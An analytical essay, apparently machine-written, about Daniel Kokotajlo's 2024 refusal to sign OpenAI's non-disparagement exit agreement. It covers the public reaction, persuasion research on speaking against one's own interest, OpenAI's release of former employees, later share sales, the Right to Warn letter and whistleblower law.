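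Alexander's worry about money invested in hype also raises the question of whether Kokotajlo still had a financial interest in OpenAI. He kept his units, so he had a stake in the company's success until he sold them, although he had shown that he would not let it silence him. A listener who believes he lost the equity may wrongly conclude that he had no conflict of interest.

Patel was more concerned that listeners would underestimate the refusal because they knew the outcome. He stressed that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both thought they were losing their equity when they refused, and that neither saw the refusal as "just a show".

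### Praise and accusations of greed on LessWrong

Readers in the thread that simeon_c started in spring 2024 first reacted with gratitude. simeon_c called the refusal "a public service", and someone who asked about the 85% figure wrote "hats off!" before getting an answer. Another participant appreciated that Kokotajlo was not speaking loudly when he did not yet have anything loud to say.

Kokotajlo's supporters did not assume that his money was safe. The day after Altman apologized, one of them noticed that Altman had offered to help former employees who had signed the old agreements but had not mentioned those who had refused. The supporter suggested that Kokotajlo contact Altman anyway and report back.

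Other participants treated the refusal as a clue to what he knew. One asked whether he could describe any "hypothetical" concerns that might make someone in his position quit. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI had changed its charter so that it could work with the military, and another person answered that the charter hadn't changed. Another commenter wondered whether the board was secretly seeking the defense industry's help to become less dependent on Microsoft, then admitted that these were "wild speculations".

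Kokotajlo had already said in the thread that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say. But many people naturally assume that someone who risks a fortune for the freedom to speak must know something terrible. Readers who assume this will look for the secret and feel let down if none appears.

In a separate LessWrong discussion a little later, a commenter was shocked that nobody before Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and wrote, "holy cow are people greedy." The remark was unfair to former employees who hadn't noticed the clause, and nobody has established that Kokotajlo was the first to refuse.

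Someone replied that the charge was uncharitable for a different reason, which was that departing employees might have believed the terms were standard. They also asked whether the accuser would really pay millions of dollars to be able to "say more critical things on Twitter" when hardly anyone would care. A third commenter, a self-described "trust fund baby" who liked to think they cared about the future of humanity, said they would consider refusing but would "probably take the money".

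The reply is convincing for most employees. An engineer who leaves for a better job and has no particular complaint about OpenAI would gain almost nothing by giving up her $480,000. The person who made the argument acknowledged that it is less convincing for safety researchers, who are more likely to learn things the public should hear. But they doubted that even Kokotajlo had been able to share much about AI safety that the world needed to know, and pointed out that most of the criticism of OpenAI was now about the exit papers themselves.

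Exposing the exit papers was useful in itself. Because Kokotajlo hadn't signed them, he could talk about them in public, unlike people who had. This helped journalists and other former employees discuss them.

### Admiring the refusal without sharing the alarm

Some people admired Kokotajlo but thought the fuss about OpenAI was excessive. Austin and Linch, who worked for the charitable funders Manifund and EA Funds, recorded a conversation about this on 22 May 2024, just before Vox published the company's documents. Austin, who usually defended OpenAI, called the refusal a "brave maneuver" and thought people were probably right to praise it, but he also thought they were making "a mountain out of a molehill" over the agreements.

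Austin compared OpenAI's executives to himself. When he needed a contract, he used a template from a website, ticked the boxes that seemed safest for his company and moved on. He doubted that OpenAI would ever use a non-disparagement clause against someone who revealed a true and serious scandal, because the public would side with the former employee. He guessed that people who had left OpenAI weren't saying much because "there isn't much to say". He had recently left Manifold, a prediction-market company, and thought outsiders could have wrongly inferred a bitter feud from his public statements.

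Linch answered that a clause can silence people without a lawsuit, because anyone who is undecided about speaking will keep quiet. This matters most when there is no single shocking document. Each former employee may have seen one part of a pattern, and if they all decide that their own part is too small to be worth the risk, nobody outside the company will recognize the whole. Linch also pointed out that Austin was unusually open and had criticized Manifold when he left.

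The documents Vox published that day make the comparison with a template hard to accept, because OpenAI's representatives had personally told employees who asked for more time that not signing could affect their equity. Austin could still have been right that most former employees had little to reveal. Linch proposed testing this by seeing how much criticism appeared once people felt safe. If little appeared, Linch would think better of OpenAI.

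Austin, who was following a prediction market on whether Kokotajlo would get his equity back, said that returning it would be some evidence that OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. Linch agreed. OpenAI promised the next day not to cancel anyone's vested units, but by then it was under heavy public pressure, so the promise was weaker evidence of good intentions than it would have been a month earlier.

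Their conversation also shows how easy it is to misjudge the sum. Austin remembered the share as about 80% and said that, for example, if Kokotajlo had $1 million left, he might have given up $4 million, which is more than twice the figure Kokotajlo gave the Times two weeks later.

### The complaint that the allegations were thin

The most important objection came on 4 June 2024, when Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. In the Times report, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, about Microsoft's early tests of a new Bing, which Microsoft denied at the time.

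Platformer quoted from the Times report but did not mention the $1.7 million. It judged the warning by its contents, and preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner published the same day. Platformer thought the paper's hypotheses were still untestable, but the paper set out a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and explained the dangers along the way. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign OpenAI's documents, but Platformer left that out too, saying only that OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking.

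Platformer objected that the charges felt "so thin", but it also suggested a possible explanation: the letter said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from describing their concerns. This fits Kokotajlo's position, since he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations from when he joined. He could call the company reckless, but the internal documents or test results that would have supported the accusation might have been confidential.

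One participant in simeon_c's thread had spoken to several former full-time OpenAI employees and thought their agreements seemed very restrictive. In this person's experience, people who are unsure what a secrecy agreement covers tend to say almost nothing about the organization. Another participant disagreed and argued that ordinary non-disclosure agreements are reasonable and leave people free to discuss anything they learned elsewhere. Kokotajlo was probably cautious about what he said, given how much he feared breaking the law by accident.

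One weakness of the reply is that former employees will say they are bound by confidentiality whether they are hiding something important or have nothing to hide, so an outsider can't tell which is true. Another is that whether readers find Kokotajlo's explanation plausible depends on whether they already trust him.

Platformer complained that such letters have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". Confidentiality also can't fully explain this omission, because a former governance researcher could describe the tests a company should run before releasing a model, or who should have the power to stop a release, without revealing any secrets. I think Platformer's criticism was fair on this point.

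It predicted that the letter would be a "Rorschach test" that readers would interpret differently. Those who feared that AI could destroy humanity would welcome evidence that some insiders took the danger seriously. Others would see one more group of "doomers" making dire predictions without proof. If this is right, the researchers' willingness to risk their equity may mostly have made people more confident of what they already believed.

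### Experiments on speaking against one's interest

Psychologists have studied a related kind of persuasion, testimony against interest, since at least the 1960s. Listeners may trust a statement more when making it harms the speaker's own interests. If a baker tells you that the shop across the road has better bread, you will probably believe her, because she would rather sell you her own.

In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal was more persuasive when he argued that the authorities should have more power, which would be bad for criminals like him, than when he argued that they should have less. But he would have suffered only if other people had acted on his advice.

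Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at why listeners react this way. According to Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river forever. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river.

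The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. Some learned that he had previously worked with industrial interests, others with environmental ones. Some learned that he was speaking to the company's workers, others to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what people would expect from his background or audience.

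A lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, which the researchers called reporting bias. A lawyer with an environmental background seemed sincere, but people suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts, or knowledge bias. Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive.

Kokotajlo's willingness to forfeit a great deal to speak freely is good evidence that he was saying what he believed (no reporting bias), but his background could still have skewed his beliefs (knowledge bias). A reader who sees him as an OpenAI insider will be surprised to hear him criticize the company and may trust him more, while one who sees him as a longtime believer in AI catastrophe will expect his warning and may think him sincere but biased.

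One critic of *AI 2027* suspected that Kokotajlo was still biased by OpenAI's assumptions about AI. When a LessWrong commenter pointed out that he had left the company over safety, the critic replied that leaving showed at least one serious disagreement with OpenAI, but not that he had stopped relying on its assumptions. The critic thought the dispute looked like "jockeying for minor changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy" to someone further from the company. Losing $1.7 million would not have answered this objection, since people can make real sacrifices for beliefs they picked up from their employer.

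### How strong is the effect?

Wood ran a follow-up experiment to see whether the effect also worked on people who disagreed with the speaker. She recruited 487 female psychology students and excluded 120 who had no clear opinion on the topic. Of the rest, 288 read an interview with a fictional student called Jim H. about whether to restrict pornography on campus. The other 79 predicted what he would say without reading his argument.

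Jim always disagreed with the reader, either moderately or strongly. Some readers first learned that he firmly supported free speech or firmly opposed unlimited free speech, and others learned nothing about his views. It was therefore surprising when a supporter of free speech wanted to restrict pornography, but not when he opposed restrictions.

Readers thought Jim was less biased and more objective when his position surprised them, and they attributed it more to the factual evidence. The effect on their own opinions was much weaker. The difference among the three groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither a surprising nor a predictable Jim was reliably more or less persuasive than one whose background was unknown.

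Wood's thesis also contradicts itself about which version of Jim changed more opinions. It was the predictable Jim according to a sentence in the results, but the surprising Jim according to the discussion. The discussion fits the ratings of bias better, so the sentence in the results is probably a mistake. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that a surprising speaker seems fair than that he changes minds.

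Readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them than when they knew nothing about him. Among those he surprised, the ones who thought him least biased tended to remember fewer arguments. Perhaps people who have decided that a speaker is fair feel less need to follow his reasoning. If so, a reader impressed by Kokotajlo's refusal might make the mistake of examining his claims less carefully.

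Wood had expected readers to reject an extreme position whoever held it, but strong statements changed opinions about as much as moderate ones. This finding may not apply to someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%. Jim's extreme position was only that he "definitely" wanted or didn't want a restriction on campus, which is much milder than predicting the possible end of humanity.

Wood's review of earlier work is more favorable to the general idea. In nine studies, including Walster and colleagues', speakers who took unexpected positions were generally more persuasive, and people rated them as more honest, impartial and expert. The higher expertise ratings resemble Alexander's step from honesty to competence, so he may have made a common mistake. But Wood also cited studies in which the predicted effect did not appear. In one, a speaker who said what people expected lost a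 little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about.

Later research on politicians found a similar gain in trust. In three studies, participants saw a politician either praise an opponent or do something more self-serving, such as attack the opponent or praise himself. Participants had more trust in the politician who praised an opponent and were more willing to consider voting for him. The effect was not limited to supporters of one party. But if generosity wins a politician votes, it soon serves his own interests. Kokotajlo's refusal also improved his reputation, but he risked losing far more.

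Some listeners will see people who speak out against an employer as disloyal, a suspicion that the mayoral candidate and Jim did not face. *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers’ Moral Characters* (2025) argues that people call the same whistleblower a hero or a traitor depending on the motives they attribute to him, and reports three studies of this idea. Hearing that Kokotajlo risked his equity should make it harder to believe that he criticized OpenAI for money. It does less to dispel the suspicion that he wanted revenge or fame, and someone who values loyalty above everything may not care what he was prepared to lose.

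### A test with four versions of the story

None of these persuasion experiments concerned OpenAI or had a speaker who stood to lose a stated sum of money. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same warning from a researcher who had left an AI company, and change only what they learned about the researcher's equity. The researcher should be fictional, because Kokotajlo kept his equity. Telling participants that he had lost it would be false, and some of them would know that.

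Every version would mention that the researcher had refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. They would then continue as follows.

| Version | What participants learn about the money |
|---|---|
| No sum | Nothing |
| Risked | He expected to lose $1.7 million in equity by refusing |
| Lost | He expected to lose $1.7 million, and the company canceled his equity |
| Kept | He expected to lose $1.7 million, but the company later let him keep it |

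Comparing the "risked" and "no sum" versions would show whether hearing about the money makes people trust the warning more. Comparing "lost" with "kept" would show whether the outcome also affects their trust. They have little reason to trust the researcher more for losing the money, because he made the same decision with the same expectations in both versions. If they do, an introduction that wrongly says he lost it gives him an unearned advantage. Rodriguez's spoken introduction is closest to the "lost" version.

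Like most accounts of Kokotajlo's refusal, the "risked" version doesn't mention that he kept his equity. The researchers could ask participants who read it what they think happened to the equity. If most assume he lost it, even a carefully worded "risked" would mislead readers, and journalists would need to add that he kept it.

The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose participants rate their trust from 0 to 100, and their ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points. The researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 1,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 6,300 people in total. Wood had roughly 96 readers for each version of Jim's background, enough to reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more on this scale.

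Participants should rate the researcher's honesty, his expertise and the truth of his warning separately. Half of them could read a claim about something he saw at the company, such as a test that went ahead without approval, and the other half a forecast that AI will soon become dangerous. If learning that he risked his equity raised belief in both claims equally, participants would be treating his honesty as evidence that he can predict the future.

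## What changed after OpenAI released its former employees

In the release of 23 May 2024, OpenAI committed not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also committed to dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers for future departures and to freeing former employees from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (quoted by Bloomberg).

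Kokotajlo had not signed an exit agreement, so only OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units affected him directly. A former employee who had signed one in 2021 gained more, because before the release OpenAI could have tried to take her vested units over a single harsh remark.

The exception for mutual clauses is understandable, because without it OpenAI would still have to keep its promise not to disparage former employees who were now free to disparage it. But usually only people with bargaining power get a mutual clause. Kelsey Piper wrote on LessWrong that Ilya Sutskever had one and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. Jacob Hilton guessed that the exception covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If so, some of OpenAI's best-informed potential critics were still barred from disparaging it.

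### "Does not intend to enforce" and "is releasing you"

OpenAI said in a press statement, which Quartz reprinted, that it would "release" former employees. The emails they received varied, and three former employees described the wording on LessWrong.

| Who reported it | What OpenAI wrote | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | It "does not intend to enforce" | The whole exit agreement |
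| Jeremy Schlatter | It "is releasing you" | Only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation promises |
| Beth Barnes | It would release her | The same two promises in her general release |
| Beth Barnes | It "does not intend to enforce" | Those promises in other documents she had signed |

A non-solicitation promise is a promise not to recruit former colleagues or take away business contacts.

"Is releasing you" describes something OpenAI has done, while "does not intend to enforce" describes only its plans, which can change. But the weaker wording covered more, because it applied to the whole agreement, including the clause that forbade people to mention the agreement.

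When Schlatter's email arrived, he wanted to say publicly that he was free. Then he noticed that it did not cover the clause forbidding him to acknowledge that the agreement had existed, so he couldn't say that OpenAI had released him from it. He wrote to human resources for permission and got it. He admitted that he might have been unusually pedantic, but thought others might be keeping quiet for the same reason.

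Barnes thought the legal status of the informal email she received was unclear, because her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that any of the emails were binding, because the former employees had given nothing in exchange and the sender might not have had the authority to change a contract. He wanted OpenAI to sign new agreements.

These doubts matter less for past statements than for future ones. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example signed the general release, received the weaker email and then published a critical article. If OpenAI sued her over the article, she could argue that she had relied on the email. Courts are often unwilling to let a company punish someone for relying on its written assurance. But OpenAI might be able to tell her that, from then on, it would enforce her promise not to disparage the company.

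OpenAI would have had little to gain by trying to enforce the agreement. Barnes's lawyers had advised her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and Hilton pointed out that enforcing it would have looked extremely bad. In his view, the contract worked mainly by making people feel constrained. An ambiguous email can have that effect on a cautious person even if no court would rule against her.

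### Who was freed

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Some LessWrong users suspected that the company had left out the people most likely to criticize it. Anyone still bound was forbidden to say so, so a selective release could look like a general one from outside. These users also found it strange that so few former employees with jobs in AI policy or safety testing had announced their release.

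Piper had better information than anyone else in the discussion. Before the release, she had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees. All of them later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others had since confirmed it. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email releasing them, apart from people with mutual non-disparagement clauses. Those who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but OpenAI released them if they wrote to human resources.

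Piper's first six contacts had all been released, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not leave out half of the signers. If each signer had a 50% chance of being released, the chance that all six would be free is 1 in 64. The evidence that OpenAI did not leave out one person in ten is much weaker, since all six would then be free 53% of the time. Both calculations assume that her contacts were typical. Piper thought they were, in the sense that OpenAI could not have picked them out as a group.

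She also argued that a selective release would have been unpopular, hard to keep secret and not very useful to a company already under attack. She expected anyone left out would have contacted her anonymously, and she posted her phone number so that they could. Hilton, who had been released himself, thought most people were silent because they were still deciding what to say, or did not want to be associated with a controversy or disparage their old employer.

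Only people who had left before 2019 still had to know about the change and ask to be released. Those who preferred not to draw OpenAI's attention may never have asked.

### Saying that one is under no secret agreement

After the exit papers became public, some people in AI began to post statements that they had signed "no contracts or agreements whose existence I cannot mention". This lets people who are free of secret agreements say so, even though those bound by one can't disclose it. They borrowed the idea from the warrant canary, a statement that internet companies publish regularly to say they have received no secret government orders. A company that receives one isn't allowed to tell its customers, but it can stop publishing the statement, and attentive customers will notice.

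For this to work, the statement needs a date and a promise to renew it, because an undated one may be out of date. One participant in a LessWrong discussion promised to update his at least once a year. Readers still can't tell whether someone who misses an update has signed something or forgotten.

The legal basis is also weaker than for the original warrant canaries. US law strongly limits the government's power to force people to lie, but those limits don't apply to a private employer, and a contract could forbid its signer to take down an existing statement. A company that demanded this would be asking someone, in writing, to deceive the public, which would be hard to defend if the contract leaked.

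A researcher who has openly signed a promise not to criticize OpenAI could truthfully say that she has no secret agreements. Cullen O'Keefe's statement that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI" is more useful for judging what he says about the company because it addresses the promise itself.

As more former employees say they are free to speak, silence becomes more informative. Imagine 100 former employees, ten of whom are still bound. If nobody makes a statement, an observer should give each of them a 10% chance of being bound. If 72 of the 90 free people say they are free, ten of the remaining 28 are bound, so the chance for each silent person rises to about 36%. That is unfair to the other 18, who may only dislike posting about their contracts, but they can correct the impression with one sentence.

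### What OpenAI could still do

The release did not mention tender offers. Former employees kept their units, but OpenAI still decided when they could sell, and could still hold them to the old limit of $2 million a round. In late May 2024 one former employee asked the company whether it would exclude people from sales "under any circumstances", and whether it would force anyone to sell. He told CNBC that he had not received an answer.

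OpenAI changed the rules in June, telling employees that current and former staff would be able to take part equally in its annual share sales. The first test came that December, when the Japanese company SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity at $210 a share. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported that about 400 people could take part and that everyone could now sell up to $10 million. But current employees had priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. Eligible people held $2 billion of equity, so if they had all tried to sell everything, former employees would have been left with the fifth that SoftBank didn't buy.

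Under the old rules, a former employee with $6 million of vested units needed three rounds to sell them. In December 2024 she could sell them all at once if enough current employees kept theirs, but otherwise the old limit applied. The change improved the terms for former employees without making them quite equal to those for current employees. OpenAI also relaxed its rules for people who had joined competitors. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to meet the conditions for selling any OpenAI equity he still had.

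Later sales were larger. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and OpenAI raised the limit to $30 million a person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff instead of bringing in outside investors, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI also decided who could sell in that sale.

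In October 2025, the same month as the sale, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It replaced its profit participation units with ordinary stock, which has no cap on gains. There seems to be no public information on whether the new stock kept the old clause that let OpenAI buy out former employees against their will. The release had not mentioned that clause.

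A stock market listing would end most of OpenAI's power over former employees' share sales, because shareholders in a public company can sell without asking it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company had put off its listing and now expected it in the first half of 2027. Until then, most former employees still depend on OpenAI to arrange sales.

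The release also left confidentiality obligations in place, though OpenAI softened the penalty for breaking them. According to Hilton, the agreements people signed when they joined had put their vested equity at risk if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included leaking, but OpenAI withdrew this term around the same time. Employees who leaked could still lose their jobs and face a claim for damages.

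### What became of Kokotajlo's equity

By the end of May 2024, Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had his vested equity. OpenAI had never canceled it, though his lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, reportedly described it as restored. The company dropped its threat before Kokotajlo's 60 days to sign had run out.

Kokotajlo does not appear to have said publicly what he did with his equity afterwards. He could have sold some in the December 2024 sale, which was limited to equity granted more than two years earlier. He had joined in 2022, so at least part of his equity probably qualified. By the October 2025 sale, anything he had received before October 2023 would also have been old enough. He could also have donated some. OpenAI had stopped allowing equity donations, but in November 2025 it told current and former staff that they could donate again, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes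 program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

If he kept all his equity, it is now worth far more than $1.7 million. The estimate starts from the tender offer of early 2024, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024). The most recent valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The table shows what his equity would be worth if its price had risen as fast as the company's valuation.

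| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Kokotajlo's equity at the same rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $86 billion | $1.7 million |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.1 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $9.9 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | $16.8 million |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $24.7 million |

The later figures are almost certainly too high, because a company's valuation also rises when investors put in new money, and the shares they receive reduce everyone else's portion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone. If new investors and new employees have acquired a third of the company since early 2024, Kokotajlo's equity would be worth about $16 million. The terms on which OpenAI exchanged his units for stock could raise or lower that figure. The $1.25 trillion is also uncertain. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI first sought at least $1.4 trillion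 and lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

If he sold at the first opportunity, he might have received only $2 million or $3 million. He has said that he values money before AGI much more than money after it, which gave him a reason to sell early but doesn't show that he did.

The answer matters for judging what he says now, because he runs an organization that publishes forecasts about companies like OpenAI. If he still has $16 million in OpenAI stock, he has a large interest in the company's success. That would make his criticism of OpenAI more credible, since it would go against his financial interest, but it could also make a forecast of very rapid progress look like promotion. Commenting on the release, Hilton argued that people should disclose their financial interest in OpenAI when appropriate, and said that he had one himself.

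### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter asking AI companies to let their employees warn the public about risks. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former Google DeepMind employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

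The labor-law blog OnLabor later described it as a letter in which nine OpenAI employees criticized their employer for "recklessly racing" to build AGI. The text of the letter does not name OpenAI or use that phrase, which comes from an interview Kokotajlo gave the Times and which Platformer quoted. The letter was addressed to the whole industry, and asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or retaliate against it "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
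- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would support open criticism, as long as people protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," an open letter published in June 2024, calls on AI companies not to retaliate against risk-related criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit." That wording clearly draws on OpenAI's exit papers. A ban on canceling equity would have left OpenAI free to shut critics out of tender offers, whereas the letter's wording covers both.

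Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the fourth principle was "obviously crazy". He agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but argued that the letter would let safety staff publish secrets, including potentially dangerous ones, whenever they judged it right. He wrote that employees had long been free to talk in public about AI destroying humanity as long as they protected confidential information. He feared that if they stopped protecting it, trust inside the companies would suffer and product teams would stop inviting them to important meetings.

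Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that her own colleagues had asked for her views on planned launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

Achiam overstated what the letter asked for. The letter accepted that employees should first use a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. But it did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate, or when it had failed. Achiam's worry is justified in some cases if each employee decides, but the principle gives little protection if the company does. An outside regulator could make that decision, but in 2024 the US had none for AI.

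Nanda wrote that he signed the letter because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about". Several readers were disappointed that it contained no disclosures, but for Nanda at least, the letter was about the rules for future warnings.

In his statement that day, Kokotajlo applauded OpenAI for promising to change its exit policies and told his former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them. But he was also concerned that the company had used intimidation for so long and had stopped only under public pressure. An OpenAI spokeswoman answered that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

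Some people inside OpenAI were angrier. CNBC reported that an employee who resigned around the same time wrote on an internal message board that his trust in the leadership "has been completely broken". He asked how Altman could expect people to trust him with AGI after failing at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

### Why the release did not produce a flood of criticism

Six of the letter's eleven OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. Four still worked there, so the exit papers did not yet apply to them, but they may have feared for their jobs. The other two had already left, and they withheld their names even though OpenAI had promised not to take away their vested equity and had probably freed them to criticize it.

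Barnes thought three things discouraged criticism of AI companies more than non-disparagement clauses did. One was confidentiality. Almost any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company would break a non-disclosure agreement, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information.

She also described informal pressure. A company can become less interested in working with a critic, enforce its secrecy rules more strictly against them, or make life difficult for their friends who still work there. Barnes's organization, METR, benefits from good relations with the companies whose models it tests. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

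If Barnes is right, the release removed one of the smaller obstacles. This also affects the test Linch proposed in May 2024, which was to see how much criticism appeared once people felt safe. Some did appear. Besides the letter, Kokotajlo told Goldman in August that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AI risks had left OpenAI, and in 2025 twelve former employees tried to support Elon Musk's lawsuit. But most of the hundreds of people who had left said nothing in public, and the test can't show whether they had little to reveal, as Austin suspected, or knew a great deal that they had promised to keep confidential.

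Barnes was describing her own experience and that of people she knew, and she had not realized that OpenAI could threaten her equity. People who did know might rank the obstacles differently. During the board crisis of November 2023, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, wondered why former employees were so quiet and attributed it to social pressure. After reading about the exit papers, he thought the agreements had been an even bigger factor.

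### The signal after the release

Kokotajlo's refusal is just as strong evidence of what he valued in April 2024 as it was before the release, because he thought at the time that he was losing his equity. The later rise in OpenAI's valuation doesn't strengthen that evidence, since he couldn't have known the equity might one day be worth ten times as much.

People who left OpenAI after May 2024 could not send the same signal, because OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer required silence and they had nothing to refuse. Even if a manager had put the old clause back in, refusing it would have carried little risk, because OpenAI had publicly promised never to cancel vested equity. If a later leaver with $1.7 million of equity thought there was a 1% chance that the company would break this promise, her expected loss from refusing would be $17,000, and plenty of people would risk that for some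 attention.

A critic who resigned in 2025 might be just as sincere as Kokotajlo, but the public had less evidence of it. Almost everyone would accept that tradeoff, because letting many people speak safely is better than letting a few prove their courage. Critics can also show they are right in other ways, such as by producing documents.

The release also made a former employee's silence more informative. Before it, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a former employee's never criticizing OpenAI, because a contract might have forbidden it. Suppose half of all former employees have serious concerns, and those without concerns never publish any. If only 2% of the concerned people speak while the contract binds them, a silent person is still 49.5% likely to have concerns. If the release led 40% of them to speak, that probability would fall to 37.5%.

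But if confidentiality and informal pressure still hold most people back, as Barnes thought, perhaps only 10% of former employees with concerns would speak after the release. A silent person would then be 47% likely to have concerns, so the outsider should hardly change his mind. Former employees can no longer blame the non-disparagement clause for their silence, unless theirs was mutual, but they can still truthfully cite their promise of confidentiality.

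### Whistleblower law

Lawmakers have since taken up part of what the letter asked for. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or to punish them for doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, a requirement that resembles the letter's second principle, and must tell them each month what has happened to their report.

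The law is narrower than the letter in two ways. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify. It also protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can investigate, but not reports to journalists or the public.

SB 53 might not have helped Kokotajlo. He was a governance researcher who forecast AI progress, and it is unclear whether he would have counted as someone who managed risk. More importantly, he had refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI in public, and a company could still ask for that promise without breaking this law.

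The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees throughout the industry, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026, more than a year after its introduction (Sayidali et al., 2026). OpenAI's promises about vested equity therefore depend mainly on its good faith, its contracts and its fear of another scandal.

### Leavers since 2024

No one who has since left an AI company is publicly known to have faced Kokotajlo's choice between signing a promise of silence and losing vested equity. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the closest well-known case, but he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

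Coxon has not said that Anthropic asked him to keep quiet, but his resignation is still a fairly informative signal. Kokotajlo had a chance of keeping his equity when he refused, and he did keep it, but Coxon was certain to lose his. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the stock and published the same message.

The timing of Coxon's resignation weakens this reasoning. He resigned just after OpenAI had released a powerful new model and its chief scientist had warned that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. His post on X drew more than 115 million views. An attention-seeker might have valued that moment more than the stock, particularly if the grant was small. The value of the grant isn't public.

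Coxon also still owned equity in OpenAI, so if he had attacked only Anthropic, people could have suspected him of trying to help OpenAI. But he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported, which makes that suspicion less plausible. Criticizing OpenAI cost him little, though, because one post was unlikely to reduce the company's value by much.

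OpenAI abolished its waiting period for vesting in December 2025, so new employees could no longer lose a whole grant by leaving before it ended. The company's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). She presumably meant risks at work, but the change also means that employees who resign early on principle forfeit less equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired just before his equity would have begun to vest, would have left with most of a year's worth under the new rule.

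Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in vested equity, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not legally sell it until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period for insiders had passed. He still told a large audience that the leading AI companies were overvalued, which could only lower the price of shares he could not sell.

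Ho said this against his own interest, and OpenAI is not known to have punished him for it. But his point was about business, and the publicity may have helped him because he was starting a company that would sell data to AI labs. His position also shows that equity can tie a former employee to OpenAI for a long time without any threat, and his wait grew longer when OpenAI moved its listing to 2027.

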